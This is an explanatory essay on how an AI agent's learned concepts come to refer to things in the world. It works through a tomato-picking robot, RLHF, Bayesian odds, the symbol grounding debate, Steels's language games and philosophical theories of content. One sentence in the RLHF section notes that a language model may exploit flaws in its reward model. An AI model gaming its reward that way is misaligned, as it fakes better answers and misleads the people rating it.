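# How an artificial agent's learned concepts are grounded in sensory data and human feedback

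## What it means for a learned concept to be grounded

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, *grounding* is the connection that makes a concept about something in the world and not merely related to other concepts. An artificial agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it, such as a robot or a chatbot. Grounding is a question for modern agents because they form their concepts in training, from sensor data and what people tell them, instead of having them written by hand. For example, a fruit-picking robot may sort tomatoes without a mistake for a month using an internal pattern that its builders have labelled "ripe". The pattern could be about ripeness, but the robot's record is equally consistent with a pattern about redness or about the habits of the person who trained it. The difference will show when the robot has to sort a variety that ripens to a different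 colour.

Here, a *concept* is an internal state or pattern that an agent uses to sort things and reason about them. A *symbol* is a token, such as a word, whose shape has no natural connection to what it stands for; the letters of "ripe" look nothing like a ripe fruit. The *referent* of a concept or symbol is the thing, property or state of affairs in the world that it is about. The *external standard* is the fact outside the agent that makes its concept right or wrong. A *teacher* is a person whose labels, comparisons, corrections or statements the agent learns from. *Feedback* means the teacher's signals as the agent receives them, so it includes a button the teacher pressed by mistake.

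### The tomato picker

Suppose an agent is learning to pick ripe tomatoes. A camera supplies an image of each fruit, and a teacher beside the vine answers "ripe" or "not ripe". The image is the sensory data, and the answer is the feedback. The external standard is whether the fruit has actually finished ripening. The agent never receives this fact directly; it receives only the image and the answer, both of which the fruit's ripeness helps to cause.

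On an ordinary vine all three mostly agree, since a ripening tomato normally loses its green chlorophyll and builds up red and orange pigments. But the link between colour and ripeness depends on particular genes, and mutations can break it. Kumar and Irfan (2024), in *Green ripe fruit in tomato*, discuss a cultivar, Lvbaoshi or "Emerald", with mutations in three of these genes. One mutation leaves the chlorophyll in place, another limits the carotenoids that would turn the fruit red, and the third leaves the skin colourless. The fruit stays green when ripe, as it does in most wild tomato species. *Molecular Insights Reveal Psy1, SGR, and SlMYB12 Genes are Associated with Diverse Fruit Color Pigments in Tomato* describes the ripe green tomatoes of one inbred line as sweet, much like the ripe red ones grown alongside them.

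The teacher can also be wrong. Glare or boredom will cause occasional mistakes, and a teacher who has only grown red tomatoes may call every ripe Emerald "not ripe". The image and the feedback then both wrongly suggest that the fruit is unripe. An agent that learned to predict this teacher's answers perfectly would leave ripe fruit to rot, and the teacher would still mark all its answers correct.

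The agent's concept could therefore be about at least three things: redness, ripeness, or whatever this teacher calls ripe. With a vine of red tomatoes and a careful teacher, no amount of data can show which one it is.

### Concepts inside a neural network

Most current agents run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. For a given input, the numbers in one layer (its *activations*) form a list, and a list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A concept in such a network is a recurring pattern in those lists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and adds that it need not match any category humans have named.

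Single units in a network often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so researchers tend to look for concepts as *directions* in the space of activations. Suppose a network has only two units and the direction for "ripe" is (0.6, 0.8). An image that produces the activations (5, 2) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along that direction, and an image that produces (1, −0.5) scores 0.2. The score measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction to the activations should push the network's behaviour towards the concept. A network may also represent more concepts than it has units by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Researchers call this hypothesis *superposition*.

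A fair amount of evidence supports the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews and for the latitude and longitude of places. It also describes a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model's text drifted towards the topic of the bridge. Other concepts have a different shape. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits the way they repeat. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the idea as a useful approximation, not a law.

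None of this establishes what a direction represents. The researcher chose the label "ripe", and a direction that scores high on every ripe tomato in one greenhouse may represent redness rather than ripeness.

### Language models and RLHF

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. Text is the model's equivalent of a camera image, and its only source of information about the world unless its builders add another.

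*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then trains the model towards outputs that people rate more highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. The model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

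$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the version that imitated people. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

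Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then warned that political positions change and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The choice alone does not reveal which of these qualities led to the preference. Whether the name is correct depends on who held the office, but the feedback records only which answer the person preferred.

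### Five senses of "grounding"

People who disagree about whether machines have grounded concepts sometimes mean different things by "grounded". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five uses of the word.

*Referential* grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world. The word "Paris" refers to the city of Paris, and a map of the city arguably does too. *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word or concept to sensory and motor representations in the same system. For example, "football" may be tied to the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. *Relational* grounding connects words to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried males learns part of the meaning of "bachelor" through its links to "unmarried" and "male". *Communicative* grounding is the work two speakers do to reach a shared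 understanding, such as when one asks the other to repeat a garbled sentence. *Epistemic* grounding connects language to a store of information. For example, MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing blood infections, took in a patient's symptoms and searched a store of medical rules and facts for possible diagnoses.

The main subject here is referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also choose it, by ruling out four other kinds, and tomatoes can illustrate their argument. An agent has sensorimotor grounding if it firmly associates the word "ripe" with a certain patch of colour, and relational grounding if it has learned that ripe fruit is sweet and ready to pick. It has communicative grounding if it can ask "this one?" when the teacher's answer is unclear, and epistemic grounding if it is connected to a gardening database. An agent with all four may still have a concept that is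 about redness. Each of the four ties one representation to another, and something else has to tie at least some of those representations to the fruit. Stevan Harnad raised this worry about computer symbols in 1990, calling it the symbol grounding problem.

A defender of sensorimotor grounding could reply that an image, unlike a word, resembles what it shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the resemblance, not the link from word to image, would then connect the word to the world. They allow an exception to their case against relational grounding. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, so its relations to other words might be enough. Such relations are not enough for "ripe", because many different webs of beliefs are internally consistent, and consistency alone does not pick out the one that fits the actual greenhouse.

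Saying that an agent's concept refers to ripeness does not imply that the agent understands ripeness or has a mind. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can achieve referential grounding, partly through fine-tuning on human norms, but they also state that internal states can have content without understanding or a mind.

Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree. For an agent that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", they ask whether the words lead it to the right mug in this kitchen, and whether they still do so in worse light or when speech recognition gets a word slightly wrong. They also ask whether the agent can follow "the red mug behind the bowl", a phrase it has never met, and whether its internal states took their form because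 they brought success at such tasks. An agent can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so saying only that its concept "is grounded" leaves out the situations in which the link is supposed to hold.

### Evidence in odds form

The tomato picker cannot inspect the external standard, but it can treat images and answers as evidence about it. The arithmetic for this is Bayes' theorem, and the most convenient version uses odds. The *odds* of a hypothesis H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 7/12 is the same as odds of 7 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for updating them on a piece of evidence E, which in the usual notation reads

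$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", and ¬H means that H is false. The left side gives the odds after the evidence. The right side gives the odds before it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so the signal provides no evidence about H, however loud or frequent it is.

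Suppose 30% of the tomatoes on the vine are ripe, so the odds that any one is ripe start at 3 to 7. Suppose also that the teacher says "ripe" for 90% of ripe tomatoes and, by mistake, for 20% of unripe ones. The answer "ripe" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 13.5 to 7, or a probability of about 66%. Counting gives the same result, since out of 100 tomatoes the teacher calls 27 of the 30 ripe ones and 14 of the 70 unripe ones "ripe", and 27 out of 41 is about 66%. The answer "not ripe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

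When a teacher who recognizes nine in ten ripe tomatoes calls a tomato ripe, the agent's probability that it is ripe rises only to 66% because of the starting odds. Early in the season, when one tomato in twenty is ripe, the same answer from the same teacher would raise the probability only to 19%.

The camera supplies a second signal. Suppose that 20% of ripe fruit looks green, because a few Emerald plants grow among the red ones, and that 90% of unripe fruit does. A green image then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 2/9. If the teacher calls a green-looking fruit "ripe", the agent multiplies this by the teacher's ratio of 9/2 and gets 1. The signals cancel, and the agent's probability that the fruit is ripe returns to 30%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among fruit of the same ripeness, the teacher's errors are independent of colour. That might hold for a teacher who judges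 by touch, but a teacher who judges only by colour would add no information to the image.

The 0.9 and the 0.2 come from assumptions about how ripening affects colour, not from the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with background claims about how that evidence arises, such as how a disease affects a blood test. Those claims can be true in one place and false in another. In a greenhouse planted entirely with Emerald, ripe and unripe fruit both look green, so the true likelihood ratio of a green image is close to 1. An agent that judges by the image alone and still uses its old ratio of 2/9 will give every fruit there about a 9% chance of being ripe, when 30% of them are.

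## The symbol grounding problem and the machines built to solve it

The greenhouse calculation assumes that the hypothesis "this fruit is ripe" is about ripeness. Inside the agent, the hypothesis is a token with a number attached, and the calculation would be the same if the builders had named the token "X37". The question of how such a token could mean anything became prominent in the 1980s, when the best-known AI programs applied explicit rules to symbols.

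### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can use the rules to match characters by shape and choose which ones to hand back. He does not know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the characters he returns as answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer following these rules has nothing that he lacks.

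Some researchers replied that a computer inside a robot would be different because a camera and motors would connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered by imagining his Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and does the same work as before.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how a machine would have to be built for its symbols to have meaning. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to more strings, never to what any of them means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language is very difficult, but codebreakers do something similar because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thought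 that learning it this way as a first language is impossible. He added that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, a claim that the debate on language models has since reopened.

A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the second learner. Its rules operate on the shapes of the tokens, and any interpretation of the results as statements about tomatoes comes from the person reading them. Harnad called such meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the words in a book. He wanted to know how the interpretation could be *intrinsic* to the system, so that its symbols would be about things even if no one were there to read them.

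The standard reply was that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad did not disagree, but he thought that finding the right way was almost the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that people who planned to plug a camera into a finished symbol system had badly underestimated it. He thought the problem arises for models of the mind and, he suspected, for robots and machine vision, but not for an automated dictionary, which can do its job without intrinsic meaning.

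### Harnad's three stages

His proposal starts from two things people can do with what they see, and the two need different mechanisms. People can *discriminate*, which means judging whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ, and they can *identify*, which means giving the same name to every member of a category.

Discrimination needs what Harnad called *iconic representations*, internal copies that preserve the shape of the pattern an object projects onto the senses. A system can compare two tomatoes without knowing what a tomato is, by laying one copy over the other and registering the mismatch.

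Copies are no use for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A half-ripe fruit looks a little like a ripe one and a little like an unripe one. Identification therefore needs a *categorical representation*, which is a copy filtered down to the features that reliably separate members of the category from anything the system could confuse with them. Harnad called these *invariant features*. Some detectors for them may be inborn, but most have to be learned, and he suggested that a neural network could learn them. The network receives the copies and feedback about their names, and adjusts the weight it gives each feature until it names the copies correctly.

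At this point the system has labels but no language. It produces "horse" in front of horses, and Harnad saw no reason to read this as the statement "this is a horse". *Symbolic representations* arise when the system combines its grounded names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" each have their own detectors, then

$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

gives "zebra" a grounding that it inherits from its parts. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognize one at first sight. With a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all", Harnad thought, composition could produce the rest of a language in the same way.

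This design also gives Harnad an answer to Searle's robot. In that robot, the camera delivers more characters to the man in the room, so everything he handles is a symbol. In Harnad's system, the elementary names rest on non-symbolic processes, and there is no separate layer of symbol manipulation for the man to take over. Harnad argued that a system that could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to would have intrinsic meanings in his sense, though he accepted that this would not guarantee subjective experience.

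Critics had already attacked the second stage, arguing that no feature is common to all the images that horses cast on the eye, so there is nothing invariant to detect. Harnad replied that people do tell horses from other animals by looking, so the images must contain something that makes this possible, and that nobody had yet searched for it properly. Learning systems have since acquired such categories from examples, which settles the practical question of whether a machine can do so.

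The phrase "anything the system could confuse with them" raises a different difficulty. Which features count as invariant depends on the alternatives the system has encountered, so if a network is trained only on ordinary tomatoes, nothing in its training pushes it to use features other than redness. Harnad recognized this and gave the example of gold. People might settle on "shiny and yellow", then discover fool's gold and have to find better features. He held that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out all along. But an agent with only its detector and feedback has no obvious equivalent of what people were trying to pick out.

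### How many words need grounding directly

If most words can inherit their meaning through definitions, the rest must get it some other way. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how many such words there are in four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. A word is *definable* from a set of known words if every word in its definition is either in the set or itself definable from it. A *grounding set* is a set from which all the remaining words are definable.

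A six-word dictionary illustrates what such a set must contain. In it, a plant is what grows from a seed, a seed is what grows into a plant, a fruit is the part of a plant that holds the seed, a pip is the seed of a fruit, a tomato is a red fruit, and red is the colour of a tomato. The example ignores the other words in the definitions, such as "grows". There are two circles, because "plant" and "seed" are defined by each other, and so are "tomato" and "red". A reader who knows neither word in a circle can't learn them from the definitions. Someone who already knows "seed" and "red" can work out "plant", then "fruit", then "pip" and "tomato". Knowing "plant" and "tomato" would also work, but no single word would be enough. In general, a grounding set is any set that contains at least one word from every circle.

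Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard, so the researchers first shrank each dictionary by removing every word that no definition uses ("pip", in the example) and repeating this until no such words remained. The remainder, which they called the *Kernel*, was about a tenth of each dictionary. They then searched it for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words, counting first meanings only | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
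|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, the smallest set of words from which all the others can be defined contains between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries were written for learners and are supposed to define everything from a vocabulary of 2,000 words, but their smallest sets are less than a quarter of that size. Every dictionary has a huge number of different smallest sets, so no particular list of words is the foundation of English.

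These figures depend on heavy simplification. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored grammar and word order, kept only the first meaning of each word, and for the two large dictionaries found sets that may be slightly larger than the smallest possible. They also thought that people almost certainly don't learn a minimal set by experience first and then everything else from definitions. Words in the Kernel tend to be more frequent than the rest, and people tend to learn them younger, as one would expect if early words support later ones, but the differences are modest.

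So Harnad's first two stages might have to cover only a few hundred words. That makes the task look manageable, but it also makes mistakes more serious, because an error in one of those words carries over to the words defined from it. If an agent has learned "ripe" as a word for redness, it will also misunderstand "overripe", "ripen" and "harvest".

### Robots that learned words

Robots with symbols linked to the world existed before Harnad's paper. In the early 1970s, the robot Shakey could carry out a typed order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It built a model of its surroundings, used the model to interpret the order, and made a plan. But its designers had worked out by hand what "big" and "pyramid" should correspond to in the robot's data, so the meanings came from them rather than from the robot.

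The next step was to have machines learn these links. In 2002, Deb Roy and Alex Pentland published a model that learned from recordings of adults talking to infants, paired with video images of single objects. Without a transcript or word list, the model searched for stretches of sound that tended to occur with the same kind of object, which allowed it to separate words from continuous speech and link them to visual categories. Roy's group later gave a robot with a vision system example sentences together with the situations they described, and the robot learned to use the words in new situations. Luc Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, called this probably the most impressive demonstration of learning from examples, but he did not count it as a solution, because people had chosen the examples and taken the words from an existing language.

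Steels wanted machines to invent both the words and the categories. His Talking Heads experiments put agents behind cameras that could pan and tilt, and his group later moved to robot dogs and then to humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. In all of them the agents play *language games*, which are short scripted exchanges with a shared goal. One round of the colour game goes like this:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One becomes the speaker at random and picks a sample without revealing which.
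2. The speaker looks for a category that fits its sample and none of the others. A category is a region around a stored prototype colour. If no existing category will do, the speaker creates a new prototype.
3. It utters its word for that category. If it has none, it strings random syllables together into a new one, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the word, finds the category it associates with it, and points to the sample that fits.
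5. If that is the sample the speaker had in mind, the round is a success. If it is not, the hearer uses the feedback to guess what the word was supposed to mean.

Each robot keeps a score for every link between a word and a category. After a success it raises the score of the link it used and lowers the scores of competing links. After a failure it lowers the score of the link it used. Suppose a robot has both "wabado" and "bolima" for the same shade of blue, each with a score of 0.5, and the scores move in steps of 0.1. One success with "wabado" changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot will choose "wabado" next time. Other robots then have more chances to learn the word, which makes further successes more likely, and a small accidental lead grows until the whole population uses one word for that shade.

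Twenty agents, taking turns in the same robot bodies, began with no words and no colour categories, and by the end they succeeded in almost every game. Steels also reports that agents who practised telling samples apart without ever talking learned to do so, but their categories differed from one another much more than those of the agents who talked. Talking had therefore changed the categories as well as the names.

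### The zero semantical commitment condition

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's and one closely related to Steels's game, and rejected them all. They judged the solutions by the *zero semantical commitment condition*, or Z condition. Under this condition, the builders may not install any semantic resources in the agent beforehand, and nobody who already has a language may supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, provided that none of these is itself semantic, but it must develop the meanings of its symbols alone.

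Taddeo and Floridi argued that Harnad's proposal fails at the neural network. If the network learns from feedback about names, then whoever chose the training set and gives the feedback has supplied the categories. If it learns without feedback, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and a person still has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. They applied the same reasoning to other systems. One learned by reward and punishment, but its programmer had decided what to reward. Its designer suggested that evolution could supply the missing purposes, and they answered that in a simulation the programmer also chooses the fitness formula. Another system derived categories from graphs of its distance to objects over time, and they objected that the coordinate system was itself an imported framework for interpreting the data.

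They objected that each design presupposed the ability it was supposed to explain, but they did not say that these machines fail to work.

They also rejected the guessing game as a solution. In their view, the version they examined, by Paul Vogt, assumed that the robots already had meaningful symbols and showed only how two robots could come to share them. They compared it to adding more people to the group trying to learn Chinese from the dictionary. That comparison seems unfair to Steels's colour game, because his robots look at samples on a table, which no reader of a dictionary can do, and form a category before there is any word for it.

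Three years later Steels declared the problem solved. He agreed with much of what Taddeo and Floridi said, including that when agents learn from human examples, the semantics still comes from humans. But he argued that in his experiments no human had programmed or taught the agents their words or meanings. As proof, he cited the agents' success, which rose far above chance.

Not everyone accepted this. Cangelosi's *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* reviewed progress on several parts of the problem and concluded that the step from labels for things to relations between symbols needed the most research. The colour game does not reach that step, because "wabado" is not combined with other words, although Steels's group later studied spatial language and grammar. A defender of the Z condition could also point out that the experimenters provided the script of the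 game, the goal of singling out one sample, the use of prototypes for categories, and the rule for changing the scores.

### Whether any learner could pass

That last objection is correct, and it suggests a problem with the condition. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can fulfil it, including the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. Their own review provides a good case for this. Twenty tomatoes can be divided into "in the category" and "out of it" in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million, and the images alone do not favour any of them. To prefer some divisions over others, a learner needs a bias, such as a tendency to group fruit of similar colour or a task that makes certain differences matter. Taddeo and Floridi report this point from one of the eight proposals and do not dispute it, yet they count such a bias as a semantic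 resource when a designer supplies it. On that reading, the condition requires an agent to learn categories without the bias that any such learner needs.

Children would also fail under the conditions that Taddeo and Floridi set for machines. Taddeo and Floridi say that a human learner has an innate predisposition for language, a language that already exists, and a community that speaks it. They allow people these resources but not machines, because they want to know how meaning could arise where there was none before. That is a reasonable question about the origin of language, but it leads to a strange requirement for a tomato-picking robot, whose purpose is to learn a distinction that people already make. Taddeo and Floridi left open whether a solution was possible even in principle.

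A weaker version of the condition can be met. It forbids builders from giving the agent finished meanings, such as a table that pairs words with things, but allows biases, goals and teachers. The colour game meets this version, but Shakey does not. Quigley and Maynard propose something similar under the name *authenticity*. Its weak form requires the mechanisms that link symbols to meanings to run inside the agent rather than in an analyst's head. Its strong form also requires the agent to have acquired those mechanisms through its own learning or evolution. A network that learned "ripe" from camera images and a teacher's answers could satisfy both forms.

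The tomato picker could do so and still be wrong about Emerald tomatoes. The most durable objection in Taddeo and Floridi's review concerns what a concept is about, which is a separate matter from where it came from. They ask how anyone could know that a system's representation of a horse, formed from a white specimen, stands for horses and not for whiteness. They ask the same about Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT. In their example, a trainer shows Kismet a green object and says "green", and it learns to ask for the object with that word. Kismet might have learned the name of a colour, or it might have learned a name for that one object, as a black dog might be called Blackie. Relaxing the Z condition does not answer this objection. The problem hardly arises in the colour game, because "wabado" means whatever the robots settle on, so they cannot all agree and still be wrong, whereas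 the tomato picker can be wrong about the fruit.

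## What makes a concept refer to one thing and not another

The tomato picker can be wrong about a fruit only if its concept refers to a property that the fruit can lack. Suppose it leaves a ripe Emerald on the vine. If its concept refers to ripeness, the picker has made a mistake. If the concept refers to redness, the picker correctly found that the fruit was not red, and the mistake belongs to the people who thought they had built a ripeness detector. A theory of content should settle which description is right. Philosophers developed the main theories for human and animal minds and have more recently applied them to neural networks.

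### Causes and information

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. On a *causal-informational* theory, an internal state is likewise about whatever reliably causes it. Ripe fruit usually looks red, and a red image activates a certain pattern in the picker's network, so the pattern is about ripe fruit.

This theory has trouble explaining how a state can misrepresent something, which any theory of representation must do. Suppose a heat lamp casts red light on one corner of the greenhouse, and the pattern sometimes responds to unripe fruit there. Most people would call these responses false alarms, but the theory counts them as correct. Fruit under the lamp is also one of the pattern's causes, so the theory implies that the pattern is about fruit that is ripe *or* under the lamp. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this *disjunction problem* famous in the 1980s.

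Changing the formula is of limited help. One rule is that a pattern's content is the condition that is most probable given a response. If the pattern responds to 90 of 100 ripe fruits and to 10 of 20 unripe fruits under the lamp, "ripe" scores 90%, but "ripe or under the lamp" scores 100% and becomes the content. On this rule, a disjunction can never score lower than either of its parts.

Another rule is that a concept's content is the condition that makes a response most probable. "Ripe" still scores 90%, while "ripe or under the lamp" scores only 100 out of 120, or 83%. This rules out the disjunction but creates another problem. Ripe fruit activates the pattern by way of a red patch on the camera's sensor, and the patch activates it almost every time, since no leaf can get between the patch and the pattern. By this rule, the concept is about the patch rather than the fruit. Philosophers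 call this the *distality problem*. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight basic theories built only from causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle disjunction and some could handle distality, but none could handle both.

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to books of 1987 and 1990, is *asymmetric dependence*, meaning that false alarms depend on correct responses but not the other way round. If ripe fruit stopped activating the pattern, lamp-lit fruit would stop too, whereas removing the lamp would make no difference to ripe fruit. For the tomato picker, though, this test implies that the concept is about redness, which its builders won't like. If they plant only Emerald, ripe fruit no longer activates the pattern, but red things still do. If they stop the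 pattern from responding to red, ripe fruit no longer activates it either, so the response to ripeness depends on the response to redness.

Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, suggested how an agent's state could refer to a ripe tomato rather than to the signal at its sensor. The tomato produces different images at noon and at dusk, or from above and half behind a leaf. If the agent's state stays the same across these images, no single image explains it, and the tomato is what the images have in common. A critic can still say that the state is about a long disjunction of images (this one, or that one, and so on). Dretske replied that an animal that keeps learning new cues has no fixed list of signals to make up such a disjunction. This reply works better for a robot that later learns to judge ripeness by touch than for a network with one camera and frozen weights, whose list of signals is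 fixed.

### Gavagai

Some candidates are harder to separate. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speaker might mean "let's go hunting" or "there will be a storm tonight". More observation can rule out the last two, because sooner or later a rabbit will appear on a day when nobody hunts and no storm comes. But it can't separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every observation of this kind has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the odds between the two meanings unchanged.

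If no situation a speaker could ever meet would distinguish two meanings, it may not matter much which is correct. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the speaker, not only in usage. If the speaker's brain had one state for "part" and another for "attached", a researcher could check whether those states become active along with "gavagai". This experiment is realistic with a neural network.

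Redness and ripeness are easier to separate than Quine's two meanings, since a single Emerald plant is enough. If the picker leaves the first Emerald it finds, that shows how its concept applies to green fruit now, but not whether the concept always excluded green fruit or the picker has just extended it to a case that its training left open.

### Selection history

A second family of theories derives a standard of correctness from the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, content in these theories depends at least partly on functions. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have each developed versions for mental states. Roughly, a state is about a condition if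 evolution or learning kept the state because it carried information about that condition.

On this account, a representation can be mistaken. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped animals to survive. When a trick drawing makes them respond where there is no edge, they misrepresent. The tomato picker's response to lamp-lit fruit is a false alarm for the same reason, provided that such responses never helped to keep the pattern in place. Shea holds that functions can come from learning from feedback, as well as from natural selection and from helping an individual organism to survive, so the theory can apply to a machine that never evolved.

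The standard hard case is the frog, which snaps at flies but also at passing BB pellets. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap could be about flies, about food, or about small, dark, moving things, which were nearly always the same objects in the ponds where frogs evolved. Neander says the state is about small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system is built to respond to them. Millikan says it is about food, because only food benefited the frog's ancestors. Snapping at a pellet is therefore a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's, since a flying pellet is small, dark and moving but isn't food. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account removes this indeterminacy, and proposes a version of the theory that ties content more closely to explanation.

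Neander's approach suggests that the tomato picker's concept refers to redness. On Millikan's approach, the answer depends on what played the role of food in training. If the picker learned from the teacher's approval, its concept most plausibly refers to whatever this teacher calls ripe. If it learned from a sugar meter pushed into each fruit, the concept most plausibly refers to something much closer to ripeness.

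The other hard case is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on these theories his states have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* states the objection that he will still give thoughtful answers to any question. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this case was the main reason naturalistic philosophers did not accept the theory.

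Millikan replies that representation is a scientific category and that Swampman's states fall outside it, just as Swampman falls outside *Homo sapiens* because he lacks the right ancestors. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first but thinks they will acquire it once learning and survival begin to shape them.

Selection-history theories face the same problem with software. If a file of random numbers happened to match the picker's trained network exactly, a machine running it would pick the same tomatoes but, on these theories, would have no concepts. A machine running an ordinary copy of the network would have them, because the copy inherits the original's history. This difference doesn't matter for predicting which fruit the machine will pick, but it does matter for saying which picks are mistakes by the machine's own standard.

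### Structure and the permutation argument

A map represents a city because the relations between marks on the paper match the relations between streets. *Structural* theories extend this to concepts. If an agent's colour concepts are arranged as the colours are, with orange between red and yellow, for example, then the whole arrangement represents colour, and each concept refers to the colour in the matching position.

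The mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell in 1928 that matches are too easy to find. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that have any structure one likes, so someone who says that the world has a certain structure has said little more than how many things it contains.

Hilary Putnam later turned the same thought into an argument about reference. Suppose a greenhouse has three tomatoes, called Ann, Bob and Cat, of which Ann and Bob are ripe. Now reinterpret the language by moving every reference along one place, so that "Ann" refers to Bob, "Bob" to Cat and "Cat" to Ann. Move the word "ripe" along too, so that it applies to Bob and Cat. "Ann is ripe" now means that Bob is among Bob and Cat, which is true, as before. "Cat is ripe" now means that Ann is among them, which is false, as before. In general, for any one-to-one rearrangement π of the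 objects, any object *a* and any set of objects *P*,

$$\pi(a) \in \pi(P) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \in P$$

The same holds for relations such as "left of", so almost every word can change its reference without changing the truth value of any sentence. Neither a complete list of true sentences nor the relations among them can show which interpretation is right.

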